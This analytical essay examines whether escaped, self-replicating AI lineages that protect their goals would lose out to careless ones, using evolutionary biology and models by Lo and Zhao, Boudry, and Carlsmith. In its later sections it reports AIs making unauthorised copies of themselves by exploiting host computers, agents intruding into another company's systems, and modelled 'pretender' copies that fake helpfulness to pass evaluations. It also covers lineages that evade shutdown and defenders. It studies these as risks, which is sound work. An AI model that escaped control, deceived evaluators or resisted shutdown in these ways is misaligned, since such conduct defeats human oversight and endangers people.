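Some biological systems combine strict preservation with great adaptability. Flies and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, yet they still use closely related versions of a signalling protein called BMP4. In birds, BMP4 helps set beak size. Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, describes experiments by Cliff Tabin in which extra BMP4 produced bigger beaks that worked, because the rest of the head adjusted to fit. Darwin had thought beaks must have evolved in very small steps, since a bird with a large upper beak and a small lower one couldn't eat.

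Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart's theory of facilitated variation generalises from cases like this. *Animal models and conserved processes* summarises the theory as saying that organisms share core processes that hardly change, and that new traits arise mainly from changes in how organisms regulate and combine them. Animals can then evolve a new trait with fewer mutations than building it from nothing would take.

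This works partly because core processes connect through simple signals that are easy to rearrange, a property called weak linkage. For example, a protein that switches genes on may recognise a stretch of DNA only six letters long, so a few mutations can put a gene under new control without altering the protein. Exploratory processes also help. Cells continually extend and retract protein filaments called microtubules in random directions, and signals stabilise the useful ones, so the same process can produce many different cell shapes.

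A conserved core can still limit evolution. *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* cites the claim that a larger core makes a system less able to evolve, but proposes that larger cores may help complex species by adding flexibility. Kirschner also sees a tradeoff between robustness and changeability, and argues that cells use energy and extra components to get more of both.

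An AI with a stable goal and rapidly changing skills would have a similar design. The biological examples suggest that such a design is possible, particularly if the protected part is small and loosely connected to the rest, but they don't show that a goal could be the protected part.

### Where the analogy fails

Computers can copy a file exactly with almost no extra computation, so a goal in a copied file faces no error threshold, however long the file is. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, created an exception. Their networks had to learn to copy their own 100-bit genotypes while also learning to classify images, so effort spent on one task left less for the other. Ordinary AI systems don't face this tradeoff when they copy themselves, but they may face a similar one when they retrain, so the risk to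 their goals comes from learning.

Exact copying also makes it easier to check successors against the founder. The LTEE researchers can compare later bacteria with the founder because they freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them, but the bacteria can't make this comparison themselves.

Changes to an AI can also be directed. Harris regards random, roughly reversible mutation as the wrong model for AIs that design their successors. A bacterium that loses a repair gene gets more mutations across its whole genome, both useful and harmful. An AI might explore new skills intensively while protecting its goal, if it can separate the two. But directed changes also make recklessness safer for the AI, because if most of its changes are improvements, it suffers less of the damage that holds back hypermutators.

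The hitchhiking that let hypermutators spread might also be weaker among AIs. It depended on the bacteria being unable to exchange genes, but a careful AI lineage might copy a useful tool or training method from a careless rival without adopting the rival's goals. To do so, the careful lineage would need access to the tool or method and a way to check it.

However accurate the copying is, broad variation is most valuable when large improvements remain to be found or an emergency requires one, and less valuable once a lineage is well adapted. So if protecting its goal restricted an AI's search for new skills, the AI would be at its greatest disadvantage early in a contest or after a sudden change.

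Conserved genes offer less reassurance, because they persist through selection, which may not preserve an arbitrary goal. Mutations occur in those genes too, but organisms with damaged versions tend to die or leave fewer offspring. An AI may likewise need some goal to plan at all, but a lineage that switches from making paperclips to making staples may multiply just as well. Selection would then preserve the ability to pursue goals but not the first AI's particular goal.

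## Would this selection operate among rogue AI lineages?

An advantage that compounds over generations matters only if lineages compete long enough for it to build up. The argument's fourth premise, which is still a prediction for rogue AIs, is that lineages that don't protect their goals will exist and will compete with careful lineages for that long.

### What the selection requires

Biologists often use three conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must vary, the variations must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. Here, the relevant variation is in how strictly a lineage keeps its goals. Selection against strictness needs:

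- several lineages that can keep themselves running without human help
- differences in strictness that successors inherit
- scarce resources, so that lineages grow at each other's expense
- changing conditions, so that faster learning continues to pay
- enough generations for a small advantage to build up

A rogue lineage that can't recover from shocks on its own may not last long enough for this selection to have much effect. In their model of how humans and AIs evolve together, Lo and Zhao include shocks, such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown, that hit every copy in a lineage at once. Copies that nobody restores leave no successors. If a shock has a 2% chance of arriving in each generation, a lineage that can't recover without help lasts fifty generations on average. With a growth gap of 0.01, one lineage takes 461 generations to outnumber another 100 to 1, and a lineage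 that can't recover without help has less than one chance in 10,000 of lasting that long.

Strictness passes down a lineage almost automatically, because an agent that checks its successors' goals will also want them to keep checking. Carelessness is less stable. If Omohundro is right that almost any advanced agent has reason to guard its goals, some members of a careless lineage will start guarding whatever goals they have, and their successors will stay strict. Suppose 1% of careless copies turn strict in each generation. If strict copies grow 0.5% less than careless ones, the careless ones almost disappear over time, because they turn strict faster than their growth advantage can make up for. If strict copies grow 5% less, the population settles at 80% careless and 20% strict. The lineage's founder gains nothing from these conversions, because the newly strict copies protect goals that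 have already drifted.

Lo and Zhao define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. At that pace, 461 generations would take 115 to 461 years.

Luck also obscures small advantages. Lo and Zhao prove that random fluctuations in the relative size of two lineages grow with the square root of the number of generations, while the effect of a steady advantage grows in proportion to that number. Suppose a careful lineage has a disadvantage of 0.01 per generation, and luck typically shifts the logarithm of the size ratio by 0.1 per generation. The careful lineage is ahead in about 38% of cases after ten generations and 16% after a hundred.

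### Blind and directed evolution

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions because there are many AI systems, some are more successful than others, and people copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to produce AIs that deceive, seek power and have few moral limits.

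In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. It is most Darwinian when variations are small and undirected, traits pass only from parent to offspring, and nobody chooses which variants reproduce. AI development fits this description poorly because engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies borrow from their competitors, and people decide which systems to release. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals.

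This is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim about markets, but it applies less to rogue AIs. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs competing for many generations without supervision might well come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. But they doubt that escaped AIs would leave their own evolution to chance. An AI that understood its situation could plan which features its successors should have, much as a breeder does.

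A goal-preserving lineage would direct its evolution in this way. Directed evolution makes a goal easier to preserve but no more competitive, because a lineage can plan only its own successors, not how fast its rivals grow. A paperclip-maker might breed its successors perfectly and still lose its computers to a lineage that breeds for speed.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) takes a middle position. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. One of its examples of an ecosystem, as Boudry describes it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites.

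Müller and colleagues think that people breeding AIs could lose control of them. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as milk and coat colour, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AIs for intelligence, which may help an AI escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, adds that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

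Boudry answers that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape, pointing out that chess programs have improved for decades and are no harder to control. He also denies that many independent users and developers amount to an ecosystem, since thousands of separate farmers bred the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, counters that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A founder checking its successors would face the same difficulty.

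Both sides agree that AIs reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks somebody will probably release some eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Such a contest would supply one of the conditions for selection against goal preservation, because every new defence would change the environment and favour the rogue lineages that learn to get around it soonest.

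Müller and colleagues don't expect this evolution to be blind either. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AIs could pass on traits they acquired in use and improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. This would speed up competition between lineages, but it would also make an existing goal more likely to survive, since a lineage could adapt before better-suited rivals replaced it.

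### What happens to alignment when control ends

Rogue lineages would start with whatever goals their developers had managed to give them. Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, in a draft dated November 2026, shows how selection could then remove helpful behaviour. Each copy of an AI is either aligned, using a fraction c of its resources to help people, or self-directed, using all of them to replicate. In normal times helping only slows growth, but after a shock people can choose to restore the copies that helped them.

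If people always recognise the helpful copies and give them no other reward, the share of aligned copies that makes a lineage grow fastest is

p/c − (1 − p) × (lineage's own capacity to restore copies / humans' capacity)

where p is the chance of a shock in each generation, and the share can't go below 0 or above 1. With p at 2% and c at 5%, a lineage that can't restore itself does best with 40% of its copies aligned. If its own capacity is a fifth of the humans' capacity, the best share falls to about 20%. Once its capacity reaches about 41% of theirs, the best share is zero.

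A rogue lineage would probably be in a worse position than any of these. It can last only if it can restore itself, and people would have little reason to restore it however it behaved. Lo and Zhao find that the best aligned share is always zero when people don't favour helpful copies at all.

Developers can preserve alignment for a while by restricting the replication of copies that they judge to be self-directed. After the restrictions end, selection favors self-directed copies. If c is 5% and people treat all copies alike, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed copies falls by about 5% in each normal generation. After 50 such generations, it is about 8% of its initial value.

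The decline is much slower if people keep favouring helpful copies after shocks. In three sets of simulations of this kind, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more through the first 50 generations, but its long-run values were between 20% and 48%. The median time to get close to those values was between 600 and 2,200 generations. Observers could easily mistake such a population for one whose alignment was secure.

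Goals don't drift in this model, because every type of AI copies itself faithfully. The aligned types decline because helping people uses resources, so their decline comes from pursuing a goal, not from protecting it. Lo and Zhao also define alignment by behaviour, not by what an AI ultimately wants. An AI that wanted people to flourish in the long run might devote no resources to them while it was competing, and it would count as self-directed in the model.

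Strict control can also leave behind a population that was never aligned. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people lowers a copy's growth by 10%, convincingly pretending to help lowers it by 15%, and evaluators wrongly fail one honest helper in ten. If a copy that fails the evaluation loses 30% of its successors, honest helpers grow fastest. If it loses 90%, pretenders overtake them, because the evaluators' mistakes affect only honest helpers. If a lineage of pretenders escaped and preserved its goals perfectly, those goals would still be ones its developers never intended.

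### Evidence of self-replication

The July 2026 *Reply to Boudry* cites two sets of experiments. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. Müller and colleagues say this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 incident outside such experiments, in which AI agents undergoing an evaluation intruded into another company's systems.

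The fourth premise requires more than copying. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they reproduce without variation. A competing lineage would also have to obtain computing power indefinitely, survive attempts to remove it and build modified successors that worked. Neither the *Reply* nor Boudry's essay cites a rogue population that has done this, or a rogue agent that has retrained a frontier-scale model, meaning one comparable to the most capable models of its time. Boudry himself thinks AI has so far evolved entirely under human control.

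There is no agreed test for when this would change. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators can't use it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole deployment's capacity to evolve, not just the model's.

Whether rogue agents can retrain their models also matters because a lineage that could only copy its weights would have to improve as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, by changing the program around the weights. Protecting the goals in those weights would then not reduce its ability to learn.

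Rogue lineages of small models might retrain themselves much sooner. Sun and colleagues needed less than three hours to give a model of seven billion weights a round of safety training with gradient projection. If a generation took three hours, 461 generations would pass in about two months. Testing successors and acquiring hardware would add to that time, and could easily take longer than the training. Small models are also the least able to run a business, evade defenders or plan their own evolution, so the lineages that could retrain often may be the least able to survive on their own.

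### Strategy-stealing

If a self-sustaining rogue population arose, a goal-preserving lineage could try to copy whatever worked for its rivals. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can use the same strategies as anyone else. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip-maker would gather resources the same way and differ only in what it finally used them for. The same reasoning applies to an AI with any goal it can postpone pursuing.

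But one strategy open to a careless lineage is to leave its goals unguarded. A paperclip-maker can copy its rival's tools and trading methods, but if it also copies the rival's indifference to drift, its successors may stop making paperclips. Carlsmith lists this as one way the assumption can fail: an agent that doesn't mind what its descendants value saves the resources that others use to prevent value drift. This saving is c in the break-even condition for competing lineages, so the failure hurts a careful lineage only to the extent that protecting its goals slows its growth.

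Other failures come from what an agent wants. It may refuse to lie or have vulnerable people to defend. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to travel to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maker wants the galaxy for paperclips, so if burning galaxies turns out to be an effective way to expand, it can't copy the locust without destroying what it is competing for.

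Carlsmith also suspects that competition pushes agents towards being locusts. An agent that comes to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an advantage, and selection then spreads the change. A goal-preserving lineage blocks this change in itself, but its drifting rivals keep producing variants for selection to act on. If their drift produces something like a locust, it is a greater threat to the goal-preserving lineage than that lineage's own slower learning.

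Agreements could help against some rivals. A utilitarian and a paperclip-maker would both prefer not to waste resources racing each other, so they have a reason to agree not to race, but a locust doesn't regard that waste as a loss. Careful lineages might also be better at making lasting agreements, because a promise is more valuable when the successors of the agent that made it will want the same things, and a careless lineage can't offer much assurance of that.

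### Borrowing, cooperation and early leads

A careful lineage doesn't need to make every discovery itself. Boudry and Friederich note that when innovations pass freely between lineages, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection weakens. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. It also reports Müller and colleagues' suggestion that a language model could identify the functions it needs, then find and incorporate code that provides them.

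Copying a rival's discoveries can greatly reduce the disadvantage of slow learning. Suppose a careless lineage makes a discovery every ten generations, and each discovery permanently adds 0.01 to its log growth per generation. If a careful lineage neither makes nor copies discoveries, its growth rate falls further behind with each one, and its rival outnumbers it 100 to 1 after about 91 generations. If it copies each discovery one generation late, it grows more slowly in only one generation out of ten, and reaching the same ratio takes about 4,600 generations. The careful lineage also avoids the losses from its rival's failed experiments.

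Borrowing works badly for skills that exist only in a rival's weights, because copying those weights would also bring in the rival's goals. A careful lineage could train on the rival's answers instead, but training on answers very different from its own causes the most forgetting. Rivals may also hide their discoveries or plant something harmful in them.

Copies that share a goal can also share discoveries freely and divide the work, with some keeping the founder's goals unchanged while others try risky modifications. In a careless lineage, descendants may come to want different things, which would give them less reason to help each other. If cooperation raised a careful lineage's growth by 2% per generation, it would more than offset the protection loss of 0.011 estimated earlier for a lineage that spends a tenth of its time training.

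Too much coordination is dangerous for a lineage, though, because if all the copies act alike, the same failure can affect all of them. Copies that share a goal can deliberately behave differently from one another to reduce this risk, but only if the lineage has planned for it beforehand.

If one lineage gains control of most resources early, while its goals are intact, it may be able to stop careless rivals from forming, which would make all these comparisons irrelevant. Carlsmith considers constraints of this kind the standard remedy when strategy-stealing fails, and he finds them frightening. They require much foresight and control, including over conflicts within the ruling system, and could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Boudry thinks it very unlikely that a rogue AI could improve fast enough to win permanently before anyone responded.

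Lineages are also under the most pressure to cut safeguards when they are racing for an early lead. Like the paperclip-maker that cut its two-day check to two hours, a lineage may skip tests to win and then find that the successors that won have different goals. Locking in goals at that point would preserve the successors' goals instead of the original ones.

A careful lineage may not need a total lead over its rivals. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives about an 80% chance that conflict in space would favour defenders. If so, a careful lineage could keep what it already held while faster rivals spread elsewhere. Its share of all resources would shrink, but its goals would survive. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about how such wars would go.

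### Three kinds of contest

Over a few generations, starting positions and luck matter more than small differences in learning speed. Suppose protection leaves a careful lineage with a disadvantage of 0.05 per generation. After ten generations it would be about 61% as large as a rival that started at the same size, but if it had started twice as large as the rival, it would still be about 21% larger. A short contest therefore doesn't systematically favour careless lineages unless protection puts careful ones at a much larger disadvantage or an early emergency requires a skill they can't learn in time. Careful lineages also have the advantage that any resources they win still serve their founders' goals.

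In a long contest in a stable environment, learning helps at first and then matters less as fewer improvements remain. Suppose a careless lineage's growth rate exceeds its careful rival's by 0.05 per generation for 40 generations, which makes it about 7.4 times as large. The careful lineage then catches up in design and no longer needs to retrain, while the careless one keeps modifying itself, and harmful changes hold its growth rate 0.01 per generation below its rival's. The careful lineage reaches the same size 200 generations later and then becomes the larger of the two. If the careless lineage stops modifying itself too, it keeps its lead.

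As with Harris's locked copies, stability eventually favours faithful copying, but it doesn't favour any particular founder's goals. A founder is safest if its goal can be postponed until the contest is over.

In a long contest in a changing environment, slower learning does the most harm. In the earlier comparison based on Lo and Zhao's growth model, a careful lineage that closed 5% of the gap per generation ended up about a third smaller after each change than a careless one that closed 10%. If harmful modifications reduce the careless lineage's growth by 0.01 per generation, the careful lineage comes out ahead only when changes arrive less often than roughly once every 42 generations. If it could borrow discoveries or store its goals separately, it could come out ahead even with somewhat more frequent changes.

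Rogue AIs would probably face a changing environment, because people would keep trying to shut them down. But defenders who improve fast enough to keep changing that environment may also destroy rogue lineages within a few generations. Selection would gradually remove goal preservation only if defenders were strong enough to force constant adaptation but too weak to eliminate the lineages.
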